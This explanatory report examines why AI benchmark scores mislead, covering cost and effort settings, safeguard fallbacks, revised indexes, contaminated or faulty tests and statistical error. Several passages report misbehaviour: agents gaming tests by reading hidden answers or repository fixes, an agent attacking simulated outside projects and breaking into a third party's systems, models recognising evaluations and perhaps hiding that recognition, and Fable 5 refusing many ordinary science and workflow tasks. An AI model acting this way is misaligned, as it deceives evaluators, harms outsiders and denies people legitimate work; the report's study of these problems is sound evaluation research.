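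A fair comparison of models at a fixed budget needs each model's best score within that budget, not just its score and cost at max effort. In July, *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reported scores of 61 for Opus 5 at $2.03 per task, 60 for Fable 5 at $2.75 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.54. Of these three results, only Sol's fits a limit of $2 per task, but Opus 5 at a slightly lower effort might also cost less than $2 and still beat Sol.

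The highest effort settings often add little to a score. On the version of the index current on 1 September, Fable 5.1 scored 65 at xhigh effort for $2.72 per task and 66 at max for $3.76. On a later version, Artificial Analysis measured 50 at xhigh and 49 at max. On CursorBench, a coding test from the company Cursor, Fable 5 scored 70.5% and Opus 5 scored 70%, but Fable 5 cost more than twice as much per task ($17.32 against $8.23).

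Costs are comparable only within one version of the index. Fable 5.1's cost per task rose from $3.76 to $7.63 in about a week, when Artificial Analysis replaced several of the tests.

Limits on time and steps also restrict how much work a model can do. OpenAI reports that Sol scored 5.5% on a test of exploiting recent flaws in the Chrome browser, and explains in a footnote that Sol kept reaching a limit of 300 turns. When it reached the limit less often, it scored 11.5%. TNW reports that the higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell, so the turn limit may not explain the whole difference. Astra scored 39.0% on the same test.

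### Safeguards and refusals

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share one underlying model, so the gap between their Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores (88.0% and 84.3%) is mostly due to safeguards. The gap is about three of the 89 tasks, and some of it could be chance. The safeguards' effect is small partly because Opus 4.8, which takes over flagged requests, scored 82.7% by itself.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, also from The Batch, describes how the fallback works. Programs called classifiers check each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 automatically answers flagged prompts. Through the API, which most testers use, Fable 5 refuses them, and the tester must either turn on the fallback or score the task as a failure. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, records the switch only in a separate log, so a tester who doesn't check it may credit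 Fable 5 with the weaker model's work.

Vals AI reported that Fable 5.1 scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Opus models as fallback, and 79.03% when every fallback-assisted attempt counted as a failure. The model used the fallback in 23 of 267 attempts. The two percentages correspond to 227 and 211 successes, so 16 of the 23 assisted attempts succeeded.

The higher score shows what customers can expect with the fallback turned on, and the lower score shows what they can expect without it. Neither measures the underlying model's ability. Fable 5.1's success rate on the attempts it made without help, 86.5% (211 of 244), is a closer measure, but it leaves out the tasks that triggered the safeguards, and those may be harder or easier than the rest.

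Artificial Analysis measured 91.4% for the same model on the same benchmark, also at max effort and with a fallback. Another difference between the two testers' set-ups, or chance, therefore changed the score as much as how they treated fallback.

The effect of the fallback also depends heavily on the subject. On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 used the fallback in 195 of 262 attempts, and its score falls from 22.90% to 10.69% if those attempts count as failures. On the Vals Index, which covers more kinds of work, its score falls only from 67.87% to 66.85%. Fable 5 had an even larger drop on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test. Vals AI gave it 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% without, which moved it from second place to 94th. The lower score measures how often Fable 5 refuses science questions much more than how much science it knows.

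Agents' Last Exam, the test of long professional workflows, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. The safeguards flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology", and Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8 partway through the work. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone and 17.6% of those in which Opus 4.8 took over. Its combined score was 22.0%, against 24.0% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 led by only one point on the tasks that Fable 5 did alone, so the safeguards account for about half of the two-point overall lead. OpenAI's tables give both models about twice these scores on the same benchmark. The scoring probably differs, so the two sets of results should not be mixed.

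OpenAI also tests its models under conditions that most customers do not have. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench without its production safeguards, but the version OpenAI released refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits. In the same launch table, the ExploitGym and ScreenSpot-Pro scores listed for Fable come from Mythos.

Sometimes a developer's safety policy prevents a test. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 prompts for 30 days, so ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on the model to avoid exposing its private games.

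### Altered tasks, prompts and scoring rules

Developers sometimes change a benchmark before they run it, as Anthropic did with OSWorld 2.0 for Fable 5.1. OpenAI left the altered results out of its launch table for Astra. The table includes an official OSWorld score for Opus 5 but none for Fable 5.1.

OpenAI did accept altered results for BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design. Its table gives 95.9% for Astra and 84.3% for Fable 5.1, but according to a footnote, the Claude scores reflect three modifications to the test. Astra's true lead is probably larger than 11.6 points if the modifications raised the Claude scores by repairing faulty tasks, and smaller if they made the test harder.

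OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions on FrontierCode 1.1, which grades whether a maintainer would accept a patch. The instructions were to avoid unnecessary test files and unrelated cleanup, reuse existing utilities, follow the project's conventions and aim for "clean, mergeable code". FrontierCode's grader rewards similar qualities, so the instructions may have raised the score. OpenAI says that it did not optimise them for the test and that Codex uses similar ones, so Codex users should get much of the same benefit. Astra scored 53.3% on the Main set, 5.8 points more than Sol, but the footnote describing the instructions applies only to Astra. Running Astra again without the instructions would show how much of its lead came from the model.

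A scoring rule can change a score even more than a prompt can. Astra scored 68.5% on AutomationBench-AA with partial credit, but Artificial Analysis also reports that Astra completed 41.6% of the workflows in full. That is almost the same as OpenAI's 41.4%, so the scoring rule accounts for nearly all of the gap between 68.5% and 41.4%.

OpenAI also changed several scores after it published its launch page. TNW reports that *Fortune* compared saved copies of the page and found that Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score changed from 87.8% to 78%, and then to 83%. On the 41 problems in Tier 4, these scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the harness and the run.

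### New versions of the same test

Between June and September 2026, Fable 5's score on the Intelligence Index fell from 64.9 to 50. The underlying model had not changed, but Artificial Analysis had revised the index several times:

| Date | Index version | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | 4.0 | 64.9 | – |
| 16 June | 4.1 | 60 | – |
| 1 September | 4.1.1 | 62 | 66 |
| By 9 September | 4.3 | 50 | 53 |
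| October | 5.0 | – | 50 |

Artificial Analysis (2026) published its first score for Fable 5 on the day Anthropic released the model. A week later, it replaced two of the agent benchmarks with harder ones, changed how it ran GDPval-AA and dropped a test that no longer separated the leading models. Fable 5 lost about five points but stayed in first place.

Changing the graders and correcting the tasks can change a model's score. In its August revision, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade three of the tests and updated a banking benchmark, whose old grader had wrongly failed some attempts in which the model recovered from a mistake. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7 points.

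The large fall came in September, when Artificial Analysis revised the index twice within days. It removed GPQA Diamond, on which leading models score above 90%, added harder tests, and replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Terminal-Bench 4.0. Fable 5.1 scored 91.4% on the old version and 52.0% on the new one. Each version counted for 10% of the index, so this replacement alone lowered the model's index score by 0.10 × (91.4 − 52.0), or about 3.9 points.

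The revisions also changed the ranking. On version 4.1.1, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 65.7 to 61.2. On version 4.3, both scored 53. Artificial Analysis had added tests on which Astra did particularly well, including AutomationBench-AA, and had removed the banking test, on which Astra did worse than Sol, according to TNW. Artificial Analysis (2026) says in general terms that it made the September changes to include harder, more realistic tasks and more private tests that developers could not train on. Both rankings were correct for the tests they included. The index's version history lists eight revisions between June and November, so a score means little without its version number.

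Ratings on GDPval-AA, which compares professional documents, are even easier to misread. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 2 in June, Fable 5's rating fell from 1932 to 1818, but its lead over Opus 4.8 grew from 42 points to 180. That raises its expected win rate against Opus 4.8 from 56% to 74%. Artificial Analysis had also raised the limit on turns from 100 to 250 and replaced the single judge with a panel, and those changes can change the gaps between models. The new human reference point shifts every rating equally, so it cannot explain the wider lead.

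Fable 5's rating then fell again within version 2. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis rated Fable 5.1 at 1853, 130 points above Fable 5, which puts Fable 5 at about 1723. Elo ratings depend on comparisons among many models, so adding new models can change the ratings of old ones. Three days later, Artificial Analysis announced that it had improved its sampling and reset the scale to make ratings more stable as new models were added.

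When Artificial Analysis changed the reference point for its ratings in version 2.1, Fable 5.1 dropped from 1853 to 1767 and Opus 5 from 1824 to 1730. The gap between them hardly changed, from 29 points to 37, so most of the drop came from the new scale.

### Two scores for one model

| Model | Benchmark | First score | Second score | Cause of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (max effort) | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | 98.6% | Standard harness, then Provider Adapter |
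| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | Preserved reasoning and compaction |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Intelligence Index 5.0 | 38 | 50 | Low effort, then xhigh |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ExploitBench, June–August flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | Turn limit, and possibly reasoning level |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | Fable's additional safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% | Fallback allowed, then counted as failure |
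| Claude Fable 5 | GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% | Fallback allowed, then counted as failure |
| GPT-6 Astra | AutomationBench-AA | 68.5% | 41.6% | Partial credit, then full completion only |
| Claude Fable 5 | Intelligence Index | 64.9 | 50 | Version 4.0, then 4.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | GDPval-AA | 1932 | 1818 | New scale, judges and turn limit |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | GDPval-AA | 1853 | 1767 | Mostly a new scale |

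## Leaked answers, faulty tasks and cheating

A score can be wrong even when every tester runs the benchmark the same way. The model may have seen the tasks or their answers during training, a problem known as contamination. The tests may reject correct work or accept incorrect work. An agent may also cheat, for example by finding the answer in the test environment instead of working it out.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

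In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark were at fault for the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes its audit of the 138 tasks, out of 500, that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

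The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepts only one way of writing the solution. In one task for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called get_annotation. The task description never mentions that name, so a working solution that calls the function something else fails. Another 18.8% of the tasks had tests for features that the description leaves out. For example, a maintainer of the mathematics library SymPy fixed three problems at once. The resulting task describes only one of them, but its tests cover all three.

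These shares apply only to tasks that a model often failed. The 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of the whole benchmark, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit. In an earlier check, Epoch AI judged 14 of 40 unsolved tasks invalid, which implied that a smaller share of the benchmark, about 6%, was faulty. That figure leaves out any faulty tasks that a few systems had solved.

OpenAI also found that models had already learned some of the answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the task description doesn't mention. The model wrote in its reasoning that the parameter might have been added in version 4.1 or 4.2 of Django, the web framework used in the task, so it was using information about later versions of Django.

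To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task for up to 15 turns. Given a fragment of one task description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the maintainers' fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited a fix and details of the task description from the task's identification number alone. OpenAI concluded that all three had been trained on at least some of the tasks, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

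Over-strict tests lower scores by failing correct solutions. Leaked answers raise scores, especially on tasks with over-strict tests, because a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce details that a good programmer has no way of knowing, such as the required function name get_annotation. Near the maximum score, few sound tasks are left to solve, so further gains depend increasingly on memory.

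If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a paper on software specifications, gives the top score in September 2026 as 97%. A model with that score fails about 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least about 67 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have memorized the answers. Stronger models may also have become better at guessing from the surrounding code what a project's maintainers would do, and the engineers may have judged some of the tasks too harshly.

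### Tests that are too strict or too weak

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for over-strict tests in every task, including those that models usually pass. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each task's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task when both models answered no. Among tasks that earlier evidence had sorted into good and bad, this method flagged 89% of the bad ones and 4% of the good ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

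To check whether the flagged tasks were just hard, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the flagged tests in Verified and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed them. Of these, 61% passed, though some are probably wrong because looser tests also let bad patches through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. They therefore treat their estimated score gain of up to 12 percentage points for the top 30 submissions as an upper bound.

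Weak tests, by contrast, inflate scores. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that one in five "solved" SWE-bench patches is wrong, often because the patch fixes the case in the issue but misses related ones. The errors from strict and weak tests may partly cancel out. The top 30 submissions in Aggarwal and Hu's data solve about 75% of the tasks on average. Stronger tests might lower that by 15 points, and looser ones might raise a typical submission's score by up to nine. Counting the patches that passed the loosened tests would change the rank of 28 of the 30 submissions, and the stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* changed the rank of all 30. Faulty tests therefore distort close comparisons between models more than the broad picture of progress.

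When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. One day later, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported its author's audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks, done with help from Claude. The most common problem was weak testing. One task asks for a way to register on a forum without an email address, but the tests always supply one. In another task, the tests are wrong. They check whether 3 "is not one of" 5, 3.14159 and 4, and expect the answer "false", so a correct program fails.

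In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an AI-assisted review judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, while human engineers working in groups of five judged 249 broken. Some task descriptions left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour. The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the AI-assisted review in 4.1%. The count depends on the reviewer, but both reviews are consistent with about three in ten tasks being broken, which is not far below Aggarwal and Hu's 35%.

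### Separating memory from skill

A model that can recite a fix must have seen it, but this does not show how much the memory raises its score. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* by disguising the code. Their software renames a project's files and functions, reorders the code and rewrites the passages near the fault, without changing how the program behaves. Django's QuerySet, for example, might become LedgerSuite. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise lowered four models' scores by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Renaming caused most of the drop, and rewording the issue caused very little. In one Django task, an agent took 217 actions on the disguised code, instead of 37, to arrive at the same patch.

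The disguise might just make the tasks harder, so Chen and colleagues also tried it on 110 tasks newer than the model. GPT-5.4-mini, which had dropped from 46.8% to 35.6% on Verified, solved 17.27% of the new tasks with or without the disguise. This supports the view that the disguise removes familiarity without changing the difficulty. But 17.27% is only 19 tasks. A drop of the same proportion as on Verified would have been four or five tasks, which is small enough for chance to hide.

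A model can also know a project well without remembering the answer to a task. A programmer who has used Django for years finds faults in it quickly, and a model with the same knowledge is useful to a company that builds on Django. A company whose code has never been public doesn't get this benefit, so a score on Verified is too high for its purposes.

### A perfect score and a fresh test

Testing models on fresh tasks is a more direct check, because a model can't have memorised something published after its training data ended. OpenAI used this method on ExploitBench, a security benchmark in which agents try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The benchmark contains 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and agents receive the code, a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it. In May 2026, *ExploitBench* (2026) concluded that publicly available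 models could not reliably build what an attacker needs to get past one of V8's main defences. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tested.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that Astra's recall of known flaws may have inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead exploited a different known flaw from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on this version.

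The two versions are scored differently, so the 61-point drop does not measure memory. The original gives partial credit for progress towards an attack, and full credit if any of five attempts succeeds. The fresh version appears to report how often an attempt ends in a complete attack. A score of 39.0% would be 7.8 of the 20 flaws, so it is probably an average over repeated attempts.

Under the original rule, Astra's score on the fresh flaws would be somewhere between 39% and 92%, or higher with partial credit. If Astra always succeeded on some flaws and never on the others, extra attempts would not help and the score would stay at 39%. If it had a 39% chance of success on every attempt at every flaw, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 1 − 0.61^5, or about 92%.

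The fresh flaws may also be harder to exploit, because agents had to succeed against official releases of Chrome, whereas the original benchmark does not use the full browser. OpenAI adds that some of the 20 flaws may not allow a complete attack under the test's conditions, in which case no model could reach 100%.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score also fell steeply, from 78.5% on the original to 5.5% on the fresh flaws, or 11.5% in a run that hit fewer limits. Astra still led by at least 27 points on flaws that neither model is likely to have seen, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Astra also led in an outside test by the security company Irregular. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the results on real systems with no planted flaws. Astra's success rate was 63% on the easy challenges and 39% on the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol.

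Astra's improvement over Sol is therefore mostly real. Memory probably contributed to the perfect score, as the recalled flaw suggests, but nobody can say how much until someone grades the old and new flaws by the same rule.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and three incompatible estimates

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which METR predicts the model will succeed 50% of the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In some tasks, Sol had obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer.

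The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives too low a figure if Sol could have solved some of the tasks honestly but cheated because it was quicker. Counting the runs as successes credits Sol with software skills it never demonstrated. It also gives a figure of almost seven working weeks, even though, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day. Excluding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, and the upper end of the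 resulting interval is almost 900 times the lower end.

METR does not stand by any of the three figures. It adds that how much a model cheats can depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, so even the first figure might have been different with other instructions. METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

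SWE-bench Pro had a similar problem, because its test environments contained each project's full history, including the fix that the agent was supposed to write. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, caught Claude models passing tasks by reading the fix in that history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis found models copying solutions this way and dropped the benchmark.

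Whether this counts as cheating is debatable. Programmers consult a project's history all the time, and an agent may have no reason to think it shouldn't. The passes are worthless as evidence either way, but clearer rules can prevent some of them. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra very difficult security tasks in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to be available. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra targeted simulated outside projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade using it.

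### When a model recognises the test

Senior SWE-Bench originally gave agents internet access because setting up a working environment is part of the job. In one task, Claude Fable 5 had to add a feature to Immich, a photo-storage program. It wrote that the task seemed to match a change Immich's developers had already made, and that it would check whether it could get online to look at their version.

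In *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, Ehrenberg (2026) counted how often models showed signs of detecting that they were in a benchmark, such as mentioning hidden tests. Fable 5 did so in 49.0% of trials, Claude Opus 4.8 in 16.7% and GPT-5.5 in 2.0%. The check relies partly on the models' written reasoning, which is not available for all of them, so some of the difference may come from how much reasoning the reviewers could see.

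Ehrenberg found that recognising a test, though a model may do so and still work honestly, tends to go together with cheating, usually because the model starts looking for an existing solution. The benchmark's developers therefore limited internet access to a list of approved sites. They also removed 12 of the 100 tasks from the default leaderboard because at least one agent had cheated successfully on each. Removing them changed some published scores and left fewer tasks for telling the models apart.

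Recognition can also affect tests of how a model behaves, because a model may act differently when it treats a situation as harmless than when it treats it as real. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at xhigh effort and 50.6% at max, according to Gooding. Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour it saw was not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

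### What the remedies fix and what they cost

Hidden tests, which most coding benchmarks already use, stop an agent from writing code that does nothing but pass the tests, but the agent has to guess any detail the task description leaves out. To make this fairer, SWE-bench Pro adds a list of requirements to each task. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found that these lists often contain far more detail about the original fix than an agent needs to pass, which spares the agent some of the design work.

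Keeping the tasks private prevents contamination. OpenAI recommends that experts write new tasks in private, as they did for GDPval, but calls this "resource-intensive". Secrecy also makes faults harder to find. Independent auditors could check Verified and Pro because anyone could read the tasks, whereas the errors in FrontierMath's mostly unpublished problems emerged only when Epoch AI reviewed its own benchmark. Using recent material, as OpenAI did with the Chrome flaws, reduces the need for secrecy, but only until the next models train on data from those months.

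A closed network stops agents from looking up published solutions, though not from recalling any they saw in training. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) made a safer version of SWE-bench Pro, which blocks the website that hosts the original code and hides each project's history until the agent has finished, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. CAIS warns that more powerful models may find other ways to game the test. Isolation also protects outsiders. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), agents working on ExploitGym, a security benchmark, broke into a third party's systems. But isolation makes a test less realistic, since programmers normally read documentation and download software while they work. Allowing access only to approved sites, as Senior SWE-Bench does, is a reasonable compromise.

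Reviewing transcripts, the records of what an agent did, can reveal problems that nobody thought to prevent. In a private OpenAI test, a model had to pick out which of five protein designs bind to a target. Only one did, which was supposed to be hidden from the model. Reviewers found that some early versions of Astra had inferred this from the name of a setting in the test environment, which was one reason OpenAI retired the test.

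Such reviews take a lot of time, even when another model does the first reading, and the reviewers still have to decide how to score runs in which they find cheating. The reviews also depend on the agent leaving visible signs. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Transformer reports that Sol's output contained far fewer mentions of being tested than GPT-5.5's, and that Apollo's testers could not tell whether Sol detected the tests less often or had stopped writing about them.

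## Whether a gap between two models is real

Even on a clean benchmark, with identical conditions for both models, the weaker model can come out ahead by luck. The tasks are a small sample of those the builders could have written, and a different sample would have produced different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as random draws from a much larger pool and estimates how far a model's score is likely to be from its score on the whole pool. The usual size of that error is the standard error. For a model that scores p on n tasks, it is about

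standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

Because n is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

### A gap of four tasks

Terminal-Bench (2026) corrected 28 tasks for version 2.1 and kept the total at 89. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5, the model scored 88.0% on this version and GPT-5.5 scored 83.4%. The formula gives standard errors of 3.4 and 3.9 points. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(3.4² + 3.9²), or about 5.2 points. The gap is 4.6 points, or about four tasks. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much almost 40% of the time.

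*New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on a fixed set of tasks, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar tasks. Mythos 5 solved more of these 89 tasks, so its benchmark accuracy is higher. But two models can clearly differ in benchmark accuracy without clearly differing in generalized accuracy, which is the measure someone needs when choosing a model for their own work.

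The formula can also make a score look more certain than it is. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that its error bars are usually much too small on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks. For example, if a model solves all 30 problems in a mathematics contest, the formula gives a standard error of zero, yet a model with a 95% chance of solving each problem would get a perfect score about one time in five.

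Tasks that resemble each other also provide less information than the formula implies. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 school mathematics problems. When each problem came from a different template, the score typically varied by 2.7 points from one set to the next. When each set contained ten variants of each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points. The effect is much weaker for software. On SWE-bench Verified, 40 tasks from two code repositories provide about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

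### Comparing models task by task

Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5 attempted the same tasks, so their results are not independent. An easy set of tasks raises both scores and may leave the gap almost unchanged. *APEX-SWE* (Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models on its 200 private tasks and on 50 public ones. Every model did better on the public tasks, by 12.8 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 each gained about 18 points, so the gap between them only narrowed from 1.8 points to 1.4. Other gaps changed more. Kimi K2.5 was half a point behind GPT-5.2 Codex on the private tasks and nine points ahead on the public ones.

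A paired comparison uses only the tasks on which two models disagree. If model A alone solves b tasks and model B alone solves c, then

gap = (b − c) / n  and  standard error of the gap = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Suppose Mythos 5 had one attempt at each task and solved four more than GPT-5.5. If Mythos 5 alone solved 12 tasks and GPT-5.5 alone solved eight, the standard error of the gap is 5.0 points, hardly smaller than before. If those counts were five and one, it is 2.7 points. Launch tables give only percentages, so readers can't tell which case applies. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired comparison is usually about as large as that of one model's score. Here that would be 3.4 to 3.9 points, so the gap would still be only a little more than one standard error.

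At best, Mythos 5 solved every task GPT-5.5 solved and four more. Even that would be weak evidence of a real gap, because four flips of a fair coin all land the same way one time in eight. With one attempt per task, even if every difference favours the same model, its lead must be at least six tasks before chance would produce it less than 5% of the time.

### More runs or more tasks

Testers can also run each task several times. Part of the variation in a score comes from which tasks are in the benchmark, and part from the model's own inconsistency between runs. With K runs of each task,

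variance of the score = (variance between tasks + variance between runs / K) / n.

The standard error is the square root of this variance. More runs per task shrink only the second part, while more tasks shrink both. In an example by Miller, where difficulty is spread evenly, two runs cut the variance by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Each doubling of the number of tasks halves the variance.

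Miller also calculates the smallest gap that a test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, would detect 80% of the time. Running the test ten times instead of once lowers that gap from 13.2 points to 7.5, and by the same formula, unlimited runs would lower it only to about 6.6. Detecting a three-point gap would take almost 1,000 questions even if the models never varied between runs.

Repeated runs help more when two models are compared task by task (a paired comparison) than when one model is scored alone. Similar models tend to do badly on the same tasks, so pairing cancels much of the variation between tasks. Most of what remains is variation between runs, which averaging over more runs reduces. On HumanEval, a test of 164 short programming problems, Wang estimates that a gap must be about 11 points to be significant if the models are treated as independent. Pairing lowers this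 to eight points, or to between two and four with many runs. Running a model again is also much cheaper than writing a new task.

A published margin of error may include only one kind of variation. Terminal-Bench's leaderboard lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% ± 2.2, based on five runs per task. Wang criticises the benchmark's original paper for counting only the variation between runs. If the leaderboard does the same, its margin estimates how much the score would vary if someone reran the same 89 tasks, and it is too narrow for a claim about command-line work in general.

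Models with close scores often rank in a different order on different leaderboards. The Terminal-Bench leaderboard has GPT-5.5 ahead of Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points, while Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* has Fable 5 ahead by 0.6. In Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first with 87.64% and GPT-6 Astra second with 87.27%, a difference of one successful attempt in 267.

Some gaps are far too large to be due to chance. On APEX-SWE, Fable 5 scored 65.5% ± 6.2 and Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% ± 6.3. Margins combine in the same way as standard errors, so the gap is 20.2 points with a margin of about 8.8, which puts its low end at about 11 points. The next three models scored between 40.8% and 41.5%, so the results support Fable 5's first place but not any order among the four models below it. On Mercor's APEX-Agents, which has 480 tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash led Fable 5 by 4.6 points,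 the same as the gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench. The larger number of tasks lowers the standard error to 2.9 points, which makes this lead more credible, but chance could still explain it.

### How developers choose what to report

A score's standard error is valid only if the score wasn't selected for being high. The scores in OpenAI's 40-row launch table for GPT-6 Astra are "the maximum at any effort". If a model is equally good at six effort settings and each score has a standard error of about two points, the best of the six will be about 2.5 points too high on average. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's best score came at high effort and was 1.3 points above its score at max effort. Customers can also choose their effort setting, which is a reason to report the maximum, but they have to choose before they see the result.

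Fixing the setting in advance avoids this bias. According to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, the company runs every model at maximum effort and reports the average of the repeated runs, not the best one. Outside organisations sometimes select the best results too. Epoch AI's Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists only the best agent combination for each model, which favours models tried with many agents.

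Blank cells are harder to correct for. Fable 5.1 has a score in only 17 of the 40 rows, and Astra beats it in 15 of them. Many of the blanks have ordinary explanations. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 only two days earlier, and the Fable models were left out of three biology and chemistry tests because of their refusals. But some of the missing results are close or are losses for Astra. For example, the table has no score for Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, where the news site Techzine reports 70 for Fable 5.1 and 67 for Astra. OpenAI included scores for Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 in that row, both slightly above Astra's.

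OSWorld 2.0 is a less obvious case. OpenAI left out Anthropic's results because they came from an altered version of the benchmark. In Anthropic's own run, Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% and Opus 5 scored 75.4%, which is 5.2 points above Opus 5's official score of 70.2%. If Fable 5.1 also lost 5.2 points under official conditions, it would score about 72.7%, level with Astra's 72.6%. This is only a rough estimate because the task sets differ. OpenAI was right not to mix the two kinds of score, but the missing score probably doesn't mean that Fable 5.1 did worse than Astra.

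Eight of the rows are labelled as internal tests, and Astra leads in all four that include a Claude model. OpenAI decides what these tests contain and may have used them to guide Astra's development, though private tests are less likely to leak. Public tests can also be biased, sometimes against their maker's models. Mercor notes that OpenAI selected the examples in its public test HealthBench Professional to be hard for OpenAI's own models.

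OpenAI also ran some of its rivals' models itself, including every Claude model on HealthBench Professional. A company knows which prompts and tools suit its own model and has little reason to find the best ones for a competitor's. OpenAI took some steps to be fair, letting Opus 5 answer when Fable 5.1 refused and giving all models the same generic harness in its test of safe computer use. Where OpenAI's and Anthropic's tables overlap, neither company appears to understate its rival's scores. OpenAI lists 44.5% for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, more than the 42.0% in Anthropic's table. Anthropic lists 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench, more than OpenAI's own 18.1%.

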